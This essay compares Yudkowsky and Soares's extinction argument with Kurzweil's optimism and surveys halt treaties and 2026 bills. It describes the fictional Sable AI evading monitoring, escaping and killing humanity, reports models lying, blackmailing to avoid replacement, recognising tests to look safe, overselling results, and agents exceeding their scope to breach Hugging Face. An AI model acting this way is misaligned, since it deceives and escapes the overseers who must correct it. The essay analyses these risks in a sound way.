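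This reply shows how easily a slight concern could fail to save anyone, but not that the right kind of concern is nearly impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares need that stronger claim to support a probability close to 100 per cent. Nobody knows how to estimate that probability, and the comparison with prime numbers assumes that an AI's goals would be as unrelated to people as house-building is to arithmetic. An AI that learned from billions of pages of human writing could have very strange goals, but many of them would probably relate to people.

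### The Sable scenario

Yudkowsky and Soares compare people fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The cavalry couldn't have prepared for weapons based on science that nobody yet knew. A superintelligence could also think thousands of times faster than people, because the switches in a chip are much faster than neurons, and it could copy itself in minutes.

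Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the danger with a three-chapter story about an AI called Sable. A company runs Sable on all its chips at once to see whether it can solve some famous mathematical problems. As it works, Sable starts to think in ways the company's monitoring doesn't recognize, and decides to escape. It gets a copy of itself out of the company's control and acquires money and human helpers. It then causes a pandemic, and people give it more and more computing power in the hope of a cure. Eventually it makes itself superintelligent, no longer needs people, and wipes them out.

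Sable puts off that last step for a long time because it isn't sure that a more intelligent successor would share its goals, and it has to solve its own alignment problem first. Yudkowsky and Soares made Sable only somewhat more capable than people for most of the story, to show that an AI could be extremely dangerous without becoming superintelligent overnight. They present the plot as one example of how things could go, not as a prediction.

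Alexander liked the book but thought this part read like unnecessarily dramatic science fiction. Sable gets its sudden advantage from a new technique that makes an AI much more intelligent when it runs on more chips. Alexander considered this an extra assumption. He thought it moved the story away from what more moderate worriers expect, many competing AIs that improve over years, and towards MIRI's expectation of one AI that turns dangerous at a particular moment. He wrote that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a technique is likely, they should have argued for it. Google DeepMind has since introduced Deep Think, which works somewhat similarly. That makes the technique more believable, but it doesn't explain why only one AI in the world would benefit from it.

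Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. He reads the story as a list of chances to stop Sable. The company could have taken strange patterns of thought more seriously or guarded its model better, and laboratories could have improved their security. Cheap AI monitors could read everything a more capable AI wrote. He also finds the rest of the world implausibly passive. Sable is able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important open problem in mathematics, yet its makers do no real safety testing and governments have no meaningful regulations. Intelligence agencies notice its cyberattacks and blame human hackers.

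Suppose an AI needs to take ten steps unnoticed and has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at each. It gets through all ten about 35 per cent of the time, so a few more safeguards would substantially lower its chances. But if five AIs each try this independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent. Safeguards therefore protect people only if catching the first AI leads them to stop the others.

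There might also be billions of capable AIs by then, and some could help defend people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers wouldn't know how to keep any of them on humanity's side, so the AIs might cooperate with one another and leave people out. This reply depends on their earlier claim that alignment is very hard. If it is only moderately hard, the defenders might be imperfect but loyal enough to make a war between humanity and a superintelligence less one-sided.

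### The case for having only one attempt

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky called this problem the first critical try. In the book, he and Soares compare it to three kinds of engineering. A space probe's defects often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction can accelerate faster than the operators can respond. In computer security, a defence has to hold against an intelligent opponent looking for the one case nobody considered, and with a superintelligence, that opponent might be the machine itself.

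Kraus thinks such analogies can mislead because people can always find others. For example, the predecessors of nuclear weapons were explosives that already killed people, while those of a superintelligence have mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants.

Collier's deeper objection is that the book doesn't defend the idea of a sudden jump from harmless to overwhelming AI, which would leave people only one attempt. If AI improves gradually, she argues, developers can learn from each generation and apply the lessons to the next. She found only two sentences about a sudden jump, both in the introduction. Yudkowsky once predicted that AIs would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but Collier points out that they have already spent plenty of time there.

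When she made this objection in an earlier draft, Yudkowsky told her that his arguments did not depend on a sudden jump. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, on his and Soares's website, makes the same point. Their best guess is that machine intelligence has thresholds beyond which it improves sharply, but they call this "ultimately just a guess".

The human brain is one apparent precedent for a sudden jump, since it grew to several times the size of a chimpanzee's and made people far more powerful. Pope explains that jump differently in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. When an animal dies, nearly everything it has learned is lost. Humans became powerful once they could pass on their knowledge, because each generation could then build on the last. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training a single big model instead of many short-lived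 ones, so they have no similar gain left to make.

Yudkowsky is partly right even if AI improves smoothly, because there will still be a first system that could defeat humanity, and nobody will have seen how AIs behave in that position. A bridge that has held ten tonnes will probably hold eleven, but an AI with hostile goals would have good reason to behave well until it could win. Its behaviour could then change suddenly, even though its abilities had grown gradually.

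Gradual progress still helps if AIs try to deceive people before they are any good at it. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes Sam Marks and Joe Carlsmith making this case. Marks thinks that early, clumsy deception would give developers some chances to improve their methods. Carlsmith, who shares Christiano's view that people can learn from earlier failures, adds that people might catch AIs in the middle of an attempted takeover. So Collier's objection is a real problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, but a smaller one than she suggests. They need to explain why people wouldn't catch the clumsy attempts, or would learn too little from them.

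### Misbehaviour in the laboratory and in public

Developers have already caught AI models scheming, though clumsily. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and reported that an early version had lied about its goals, forged legal documents, left secret notes for later copies of itself and tried to write self-spreading software. Yudkowsky and Soares list this and similar cases on their website in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's researchers put models from several companies in an imaginary office where an executive planned to replace them, and some of the models tried blackmail. In a more extreme version, most of them were willing to let the executive die.

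The researchers built these situations to leave the models few other options, and the models may have matched the scenarios to thriller plots and produced behaviour that fit. The results show that ordinary safety training doesn't reliably prevent such behaviour when a model has a strong reason for it, but not how often it would happen in a real office.

Cases involving the public are less artificial. In 2025 some people became delusional after long conversations with chatbots that flattered them and in some cases told them to stop taking their medication. One mechanic started using ChatGPT for troubleshooting and translation, and it eventually told him that he had brought it to life and was fighting in a war between light and darkness. MIRI cites an estimate that about 76,000 conversations a day could severely distort someone's sense of reality.

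Yudkowsky and Soares stress that, when asked, the same models answer that encouraging a delusion is harmful. The models can describe what a friend would do but still don't do it. Collier finds the cause much less mysterious, since flattery keeps people talking and companies profit from that. Both views could be right. If training for user satisfaction produced a drive to flatter, that drive is an example of what Yudkowsky and Soares predict, but it is neither alien nor hard to understand.

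Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book contains less evidence than its title suggests. A more specific difficulty is that nearly every theory predicts odd behaviour from an immature technology. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to be nearly impossible or merely difficult, and puts the probability of seeing cases like these at 99 per cent if it is nearly impossible and 90 per cent if it is difficult. Seeing them should raise her estimate for "nearly impossible" from 50 to only 52 per cent.

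Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against assuming that lessons from language models will apply to a superintelligence, because a new kind of AI might replace language models or an AI might rewrite itself. That is sensible, but it means a chatbot's behaviour, good or bad, is weak evidence about superintelligence. Collier complains that Yudkowsky and Soares use facts about current AI when they support the argument and turn to pure reasoning when they don't.

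A 2025 study that MIRI cites is more useful to Yudkowsky and Soares. Schoen and colleagues found that models sometimes recognized a test and behaved innocently to pass it. Suppose that a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of real situations and 5 per cent of the tests it doesn't recognize, but never in a test it recognizes. If it recognizes 80 per cent of tests, its developers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1 per cent. If the next version recognizes 98 per cent, they will measure 0.1 per cent, and the model will look ten times safer even though it misbehaves just as often in real situations.

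This undermines the plan of learning from early failures, because the failures become harder to see as models improve. It doesn't prove that the models have hidden long-term goals, since a model without such goals may also behave better when it is being watched.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

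The incident counters one of Kraus's complaints about Sable, that it was unrealistic for nobody to trace an AI's cyberattacks to the AI. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack. This was four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack and a week after it ended, even though OpenAI had the best chance of recognizing the agents. The agents also cooperated on a large scale without permission, as Yudkowsky and Soares had warned. But they all came from one company, so their cooperation is weak evidence about whether agents from rival companies would work together against people.

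A less dramatic interpretation of these events is that OpenAI, whose barriers were weak, gave capable software a narrow target and the software pursued it. OpenAI had assigned the agents to hack, and they hacked more than they should have. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored. Nothing suggests that the agents wanted power or objected to human control.

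The deflationary reading may well be correct, but it is less comforting than it sounds. The agents still pursued success by means their makers didn't intend, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares claim training for success produces. The two never claimed that an AI would want power for its own sake. The reading is a better answer to the claim that AIs will hide their goals for years while waiting for a chance to take over. The agents attacked a real company and left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read, the sort of clumsy failure that optimists hope to learn from.

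*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tests dated back to April and that the company had misconfigured them. Better barriers might have prevented these breaches, so they are stronger evidence about developers' care than about the models' goals. That care also matters to Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because a company that can't keep a hacking test separate from the real world is unlikely to contain a superintelligence.

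In September, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Internal tests had shown that the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI is one of the richest and most experienced developers in the world, so this failure is strong evidence against confidence in present methods. However, the tests found the fault and the company held back a planned release because of it, whereas Sable's makers barely tested anything. Neither fact shows what would happen with a model that could recognize the tests and had a reason to pass them.

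These incidents provide little evidence about whether a superintelligence would win a war. The agents were good at hacking, but people still identified them and shut the projects down.

### Evidence that alignment is tractable

Most people who use AI have no trouble with it. When Collier wrote her review, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a New York Times journalist and tried to break up his marriage, but by 2025 such open hostility was very rare. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* goes further and argues that developers are basically succeeding at alignment, since models stay "really nice and somewhat naive" even as developers train them harder and harder to achieve goals.

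This is real progress, and Yudkowsky and Soares say too little about it. But they are right that friendly conversation is weak evidence of what a model would do with more power. Developers keep training a model until it sounds friendly, so it will sound friendly whether or not it is, because playing a character does not turn a model into that character.

Anthropic's own assessment of Claude Opus 4 is more informative because its researchers went looking for bad behaviour. They published the results in a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. They believed that, after further training, the final version behaved roughly like other models on the market. Blackmail and attempts to steal its own weights had become rare and hard to provoke, though they were still more common than in earlier models. So training can reduce alarming behaviour within months. The assessment can't show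 whether the training removed the underlying tendency or taught the model to recognize more of the tests. It also describes the risk from a model that could not have taken over the world if it had tried, so a developer can honestly rate that risk as low without having any idea how to align a superintelligence.

Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism is that AIs could help with alignment research, an argument Christiano made in 2022. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, this idea is now central to Anthropic's strategy. OpenAI had earlier set up a "superalignment" team to pursue it, but the team collapsed.

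Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI capable of solving the problem would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy", in a passage quoted in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*. They argue that a merely human-level AI couldn't solve it, and would say so if it was honest. Kraus finds it hard to rule out an AI in between, capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to murder anyone. He seems right, because researchers don't need one AI to solve the whole problem. A thousand fairly safe ones that each solve a small part could still speed up the work a great deal.

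Yudkowsky and Soares's second argument is better. People would have to judge the AI's proposals, and they can't yet tell good ideas about aligning a superintelligence from bad ones, even when humans propose them and nobody is trying to cheat. If developers reject every plan they can see a flaw in, the AI will eventually produce one whose flaws they can't see.

How much this matters depends on the kind of research. If researchers can measure success, for example by checking whether a method catches lies that they planted in a model, they can set thousands of AI agents to improve the score. Good results would show that AIs can do useful safety research and that people can check it. But researchers have no score that tests in advance whether a method will still work on an AI that could defeat humanity. Present models are also hard to rely on for this work. MIRI quotes Greenblatt, who wrote in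 2026 that they regularly oversell their results, fail to mention problems, and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't.

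## 2025: the demand for a worldwide halt, and the response of governments and laboratories

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect anyone, even with help from AI, to solve alignment before a company builds a superintelligence, so they want governments to stop the companies. The last part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how governments could do this.

### What the book asks for

Yudkowsky and Soares propose that the leading countries sign a treaty banning further progress in AI and enforce it everywhere. An international agency would monitor AI chips, and anyone who assembled a large number of them would have to admit inspectors. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that monitoring should start at more than eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $240,000 in 2025, so the limit would not affect people with gaming computers.

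The treaty would also ban research into more efficient ways of training AI, because such research would gradually make the limit on chips useless. Members would first use the usual tools of arms control against countries that refused to stop, then, if necessary, military strikes on data centres. According to Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky and Soares would strike even if the other country threatened nuclear war, because they don't think the members should give in to blackmail. Yudkowsky had taken the same position in TIME in 2023. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, he and Soares cite the treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents for verifying compliance.

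Yudkowsky and Soares ask much less of politicians at first. A leader only has to say publicly that her country would join a halt if enough other major powers did, so nobody has to go first. They ask everyone else to talk to people, vote and protest. Alexander thought they had spent too long on inspections and too little on these first steps. He never doubted that the major countries could run a decent arms control system once they all agreed to, but he wanted to know how anyone would get them to agree.

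### The draft agreement

Yudkowsky and Soares also put *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the website, while admitting that they are not policymakers and don't know much international law. In November 2025, four members of MIRI's technical governance team published a long report, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). It sets out a similar draft article by article, with reasons and precedents for most of the articles. Soares commented on the report but is not one of its authors.

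The United States and China would lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only these two stopped, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could add other members later and would act only by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would run the inspections and propose changes to the rules.

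The main rules limit the number of arithmetical operations in a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Developers report the run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it |
| Above 10²⁴ | Illegal |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10²³ | Illegal |

Inspectors can enforce these limits only if they know where the chips are. Anyone with a connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a registered building. This threshold is twice the one in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies". Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such groups. They would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Even broken chips would count until inspectors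 had certified their destruction. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips from its members, which would give them a reason to join.

Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models, including the ones behind ChatGPT, so inspectors would have to distinguish running a model from training one. Chips have to exchange far more data during training, so inspectors could connect them with slow cables. The owner could then still answer customers' questions but couldn't train a large model. Inspectors could also measure a building's power use, install tamper-proof cameras, and rerun some of the work the owner claims to have done.

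Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better AI chips, better training methods for general-purpose AI, and ways to spread training over many small sites. Researchers could still work on medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and other specific applications. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do the restricted research and track their employment. Member countries would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models, so officials could plausibly keep track of the most important people.

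### A training run that would become illegal

DeepSeek-V3, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was still close to the state of the art in August 2025. DeepSeek had used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train it. Under the draft agreement, a training run of that size would be three times the limit, and China would have to prevent it.

DeepSeek could meet the limit by cutting the number of weights and training tokens by about 42 per cent each. It would then have to show the technical body all its code and data, use only training methods from an approved list, and get written permission from two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese, either of whom could refuse.

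DeepSeek would also struggle to do the original run in secret on chips it didn't have to register. Sixteen H100s working at half their maximum speed would take about a week to perform 10²² operations, two years to perform 10²⁴, and six years to train DeepSeek-V3.

People could go on using DeepSeek's finished model, because the company has published the weights and nobody can take them back. But the limit on further training is only about 3 per cent of the computation used in the original run, so nobody could legally improve the model very much.

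Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody can predict what a model will be able to do from the computation used to train it, and they wanted room for error. They describe all their numbers as guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

### What the time is for

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the halt to last decades, but not forever. Alexander says they don't explain exactly how people should use the time, though they weakly suggest making humans more intelligent and having them work on alignment.

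An enhanced person would start with a human brain and ordinary human feelings, so nobody would need to work out how to give her those feelings. She might also be able to judge proposals for aligning a superintelligence, which today's researchers can't do reliably. She would share the researchers' interest in staying alive.

Making people more intelligent would be slow. If scientists found a technique that worked only on embryos, a child conceived in 2030 would probably not be doing research before about 2055. Improving adult brains would be quicker if anyone knew how to do it. Yudkowsky's 1996 "Algernon's Law" suggests that any simple improvement would have a drawback, but the drawback might no longer matter. For example, a brain that needed far more food would have been a disaster for our ancestors but would be a minor expense now.

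Scher and colleagues would consider lifting the restrictions, with or without enhancement, once alignment researchers had been successful for several years, experts agreed that the methods would work on a superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse were in place. Development would then resume in a cautious project under global monitoring. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

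It is hard to see how researchers could meet the second condition. During the halt they could study existing models and small new ones, but not anything close to a superintelligence. More time would let them develop better theories and better ways of reading a model's weights, but they would have no safe way to test those theories on a system that could defeat humanity. So after the halt they would still face the first critical try that Yudkowsky wrote about in 2022.

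### Could inspectors find the chips?

There are good reasons to think that governments could find most large AI data centres. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a ban, points out in Persuasion that TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Large data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite pictures.

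Scher and colleagues think governments can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. At the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 hidden chips would reach the legal limit in twelve days and thirty times the limit in a year. By 2025, companies had completed training runs larger than that without producing a superintelligence, so the low limit leaves some margin. That margin would disappear if the people running the hidden chips also had better algorithms.

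The draft's rules for surprise inspections also have a weakness. A country would have to open a suspicious site within 24 hours, but only if every member of the Executive Council agreed, so China and the United States could each veto inspections on their own territory. Their intelligence agencies would have to make up for this with satellites, intercepted messages and informers, though a veto by one country would at least show the other where to look.

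Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, their main model, has not worked perfectly. India, Pakistan and Israel built the bomb without ever joining, and North Korea joined, left and built one too. Historians can still call the treaty a success because the world has survived these four additional nuclear powers, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it would not survive a single superintelligence. The proposed AI agreement would also have to hold for a long time. If the chance that somebody evades it and builds a superintelligence is 2 per cent a year, the chance of failure over thirty years is 45 per cent. At half a per cent a year, it is 14 per cent.

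That would still be far better than the near-certain extinction Yudkowsky and Soares expect without a halt. But someone who puts the risk from continuing at 10 per cent has much less to gain from an agreement that might fail anyway.

### Better algorithms

Even if the inspectors found every chip, more efficient training could weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 16 H100s two years to train would take the same chips 27 days three years later. After five years, a developer who obeyed the 10²⁴ limit could train a model that would originally have needed 243 times as much computation.

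Progress also comes in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer design of 2017 produced a sevenfold saving by itself, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The inspectors would have time to lower the limits in response to a gradual trend, but they might have very little warning of another discovery like the transformer.

This is why Scher and colleagues think restricting research is unavoidable, although they say it is normally a bad idea. The restrictions would have to be extremely effective. Even if they slowed progress from a factor of three a year to 20 per cent a year, the necessary computation would still fall 38-fold in twenty years. To give the same protection, governments would then have to lower the limit on unregistered chips from 16 H100s to less than half of one. At some point they would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider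 morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

An agreement may also have to restrict what people do with existing models. Their draft concentrates on training because they judged in 2025 that existing models couldn't contribute much to building a superintelligence. They warn that once an AI can automate much of AI research, governments will have to check what people use it for, which requires more intrusive monitoring. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said that forthcoming models could automate that much. If he is right, the draft will soon be out of date, and the longer governments take to reach an agreement, the stricter it will have to be.

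### Power and war

A system for tracking chips and researchers would give governments a lot of power over people who have done nothing wrong. Scher and colleagues accept this but argue that the alternative is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest narrow legal powers, international oversight and openness as safeguards during the halt.

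Their reply is strongest for someone who expects alignment to be fairly easy, because only an aligned superintelligence would obey its owners. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody would end up in control. Their simpler answer is that living under too much surveillance is better than being dead. Neither answer addresses the power that the draft gives the United States and China, which would each have a veto over the rules for everyone else and see confidential code and data from other countries' developers.

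The draft places more limits on force than Yudkowsky did in 2023. A member with credible evidence of a banned project could sabotage it, seize the chips or bomb the site, but only as a last resort. Except in an emergency, it would have to try measures such as sanctions first. It would have to publish its reasons and say what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The Executive Council would review the attack afterwards. Members would promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression, but countries outside the agreement, which are the most likely targets, would have made no such promise.

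Mistakes would also be dangerous. If one suspicious data centre in a hundred hid a banned project, and analysts flagged 90 per cent of those sites but also 5 per cent of the rest, only about 15 per cent of the flagged sites would hide a banned project. Inspectors could clear most of the wrongly flagged sites before any bombing, if the country let them in.

Alexander thinks critics make too much of the strikes, because countries already threaten force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. But Iran, like Iraq and Syria before it, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A threat against a nuclear power would be much more dangerous to carry out, and so harder to believe.

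### The October 2025 statement and the British bill

In October 2025, a month after "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" appeared, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, the statement set no fixed period for the ban.

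The list crossed party lines. The signatories Miotti names in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Miotti doesn't mention Kurzweil, who may still have signed. That would be surprising, since Kurzweil had written a year earlier that it is very difficult to usefully restrict any fundamental AI capability.

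The British government discussed superintelligence in the House of Lords in February 2026. Lord Leong, answering for the government, said that some experts thought AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He added that this would significantly affect the economy and national security.

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted with a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating a superintelligence in the United Kingdom. In *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI adds that the government would monitor and restrict the technologies that lead up to a superintelligence, and take the first step towards leading negotiations on an international agreement.

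Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law, because Parliament has little time for them. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported, on the day Sobel presented this bill, that the government would not support it but was exploring narrower measures on national security risks.

Sobel hoped mainly to make the government confront the danger, and wanted Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027. He had joined more than 125 parliamentarians who supported ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Some of them may not want a complete ban, but according to Miotti, more than 70 asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to adopt the bill itself.

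### The bill announced by Sanders and Casar

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders called the bill "forthcoming" in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Axios noted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that the two legislators had not yet released the full text. Both the office and Axios linked the announcement to that summer's attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

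The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what Sanders and Casar call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also have to seek international agreements to prevent anyone else from building a superintelligence.

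Sanders and Casar define superintelligence much more broadly than usual. In their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the term covers any AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That includes human-level AI, such as the AI Kurzweil expects by 2029, and a prosecutor could argue that it includes some models already on sale. The term also covers any AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is close to the definition used by Scher and colleagues.

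Sanders and Casar also differ from MIRI in proposing a permanent ban. MIRI wants people to build superintelligence eventually, and its draft agreement includes conditions for lifting the restrictions. Sanders and Casar would allow the pause to end once the agency is running, but they provide no way to lift the ban.

On the same day, two of their colleagues, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced a much weaker bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the government publish guidelines for using AI agents safely. The progressive news site Common Dreams pointed out that the guidelines would be voluntary, so companies could ignore them.

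### Pacing is not halting

On 12 September, nine days after Sanders and Casar's announcement, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories, that companies coordinate how fast they improve their models, and that countries cooperate. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) that Anthropic had committed to the first of these and that Altman had promised OpenAI would match it.

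Pacing means that companies keep building more capable models, but more slowly. Under a halt, they stop until somebody shows it is safe to continue. Miotti argues that slowing down would not reduce the threat of extinction, because the companies would still reach superintelligence.

He is too dismissive of pacing. Suppose that superintelligence is two years away and the companies agree to work at half speed, which gives safety researchers four years. The agreement saves everyone if the researchers need three years, but makes no difference if they need thirty, as Yudkowsky suggested in 2023. The value of pacing therefore depends on how hard alignment is, which Yudkowsky and Christiano already disagreed about. Yudkowsky had said that the six-month pause was better than nothing but asked for far too little, and on his estimates the same is true of pacing.

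On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary. None of the three measures limits how powerful a model a company may train, so the accord is weaker than pacing and far short of a halt.

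The companies kept releasing stronger models. In his weekly AI newsletter that November, Zvi Mowshowitz listed Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol from OpenAI, and two new Gemini models from Google. Anthropic was about to go public. He also mentioned that OpenAI now had "somewhat embedded" evaluators, so Altman had at least begun to keep his promise. Some companies may still have been moving more slowly than they could have, but outsiders can't tell. The inspections in MIRI's draft are meant to solve that problem.

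### November 2026

Later in November, in a post reported by Common Dreams, Wang warned that people could lose control of a superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He thought people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that the whole industry would probably have to change course to avoid one.

Wang did not say that Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed the omission and thought the obvious course was to stop training new frontier models immediately and negotiate a deal with China to make the halt international. That is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares want. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said that there was no risk of superintelligence arriving, and that the danger came from the "technofascists" who controlled the software.

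Representative Yassamin Ansari said that Congress couldn't wait until 2027 to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Sanders called on the new Democratic majority to do both and to stop the construction of data centres. Trump could veto such a bill, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. In September the White House had pushed back even against pacing.

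## How the two books answer the same questions

Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Soares all expect machines to become far more intelligent than people unless somebody stops the companies building them. None of the three opposes such machines in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares write on their book's website, in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, that humanity should build superintelligence "someday", once people understand much more about how to do it. They disagree with Kurzweil about almost everything that has to happen first.

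| Question | *The Singularity Is Nearer* | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|
| When will it happen? | Human-level AI by 2029, merger by 2045 | No date, but soon enough to need action now |
| By what route? | Cheaper computing and neural networks, then nanobots that link brains to the cloud | Companies train more and more capable AI, which may then improve itself |
| Is AI separate from us? | Less and less, because people will merge with it | Yes, with goals of its own |
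| Can people steer it? | Probably, through better institutions, market pressure and safety research | Not with present methods |
| What does waiting cost? | Cures, wealth and much longer lives | Far less than extinction would |
| What should people do now? | Keep building, with rules against particular dangers | Halt development worldwide and enforce the halt |

### Does merger answer the extinction argument?

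If people and AI merge, it makes little sense to worry about one killing the other, but Kurzweil expects AI to match people before the merger. His forecast, as *Machines of Loving Grace* reports it, has AI matching people at every task by 2029, the brain interface arriving only in the 2030s, and the Singularity following in 2045. For a period of between a few years and sixteen, the most capable minds on Earth would have no human part. Yudkowsky and Soares's story about Sable could take place in any of those years.

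Kurzweil relies on superhuman AI to design the brain interface, so even with a faster interface, people would have to trust the AI before they merged with it. If its goals were bad, they would be asking it to design a device that goes inside their heads.

Separate AI would also continue to exist after the merger. By Kurzweil's figures, the biological brain would eventually do about a millionth of a merged person's thinking. A company that left the brain out would lose almost none of that thinking, and would avoid the nanobots, the medical trials and the slow neurons. In a comment on the forum discussion *Digital humans vs merge with AI?*, Nathan Helm-Burger similarly says the easiest way to make a merged system more powerful is to expand the AI in it. Kurzweil himself once argued that connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace with machines for only a couple of extra decades.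 This probably troubled him less than it would most people, since he counts the machines as part of humanity.

Kurzweil could reply that the artificial layers might have no goals of their own and would work like extra neocortex, helping their owner get what she already wanted. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points to an assumption that Yudkowsky and Soares barely defend, that nobody can soon build a superintelligent AI without giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. If they are wrong, a company could sell superhuman thinking that served whoever was using it, and the merger would look much safer. But other companies would still sell agents that pursue goals for months at a time, because customers want them. People would have to survive those agents before merging and live alongside them afterward.

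Kurzweil does not appear to have answered the 2025 book in public. Yudkowsky told Horgan years ago that merging was an unlikely route to the first superhuman intelligence. On their website, he and Soares also quote a New York Times account of an argument about merging between Elon Musk and Larry Page, the co-founder of Google. Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that the best of many competing kinds of intelligence would win. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist". Yudkowsky and Soares object to Page's willingness to let the winner take everything, whatever it turns out to value, but they don't discuss whether the merger would work.

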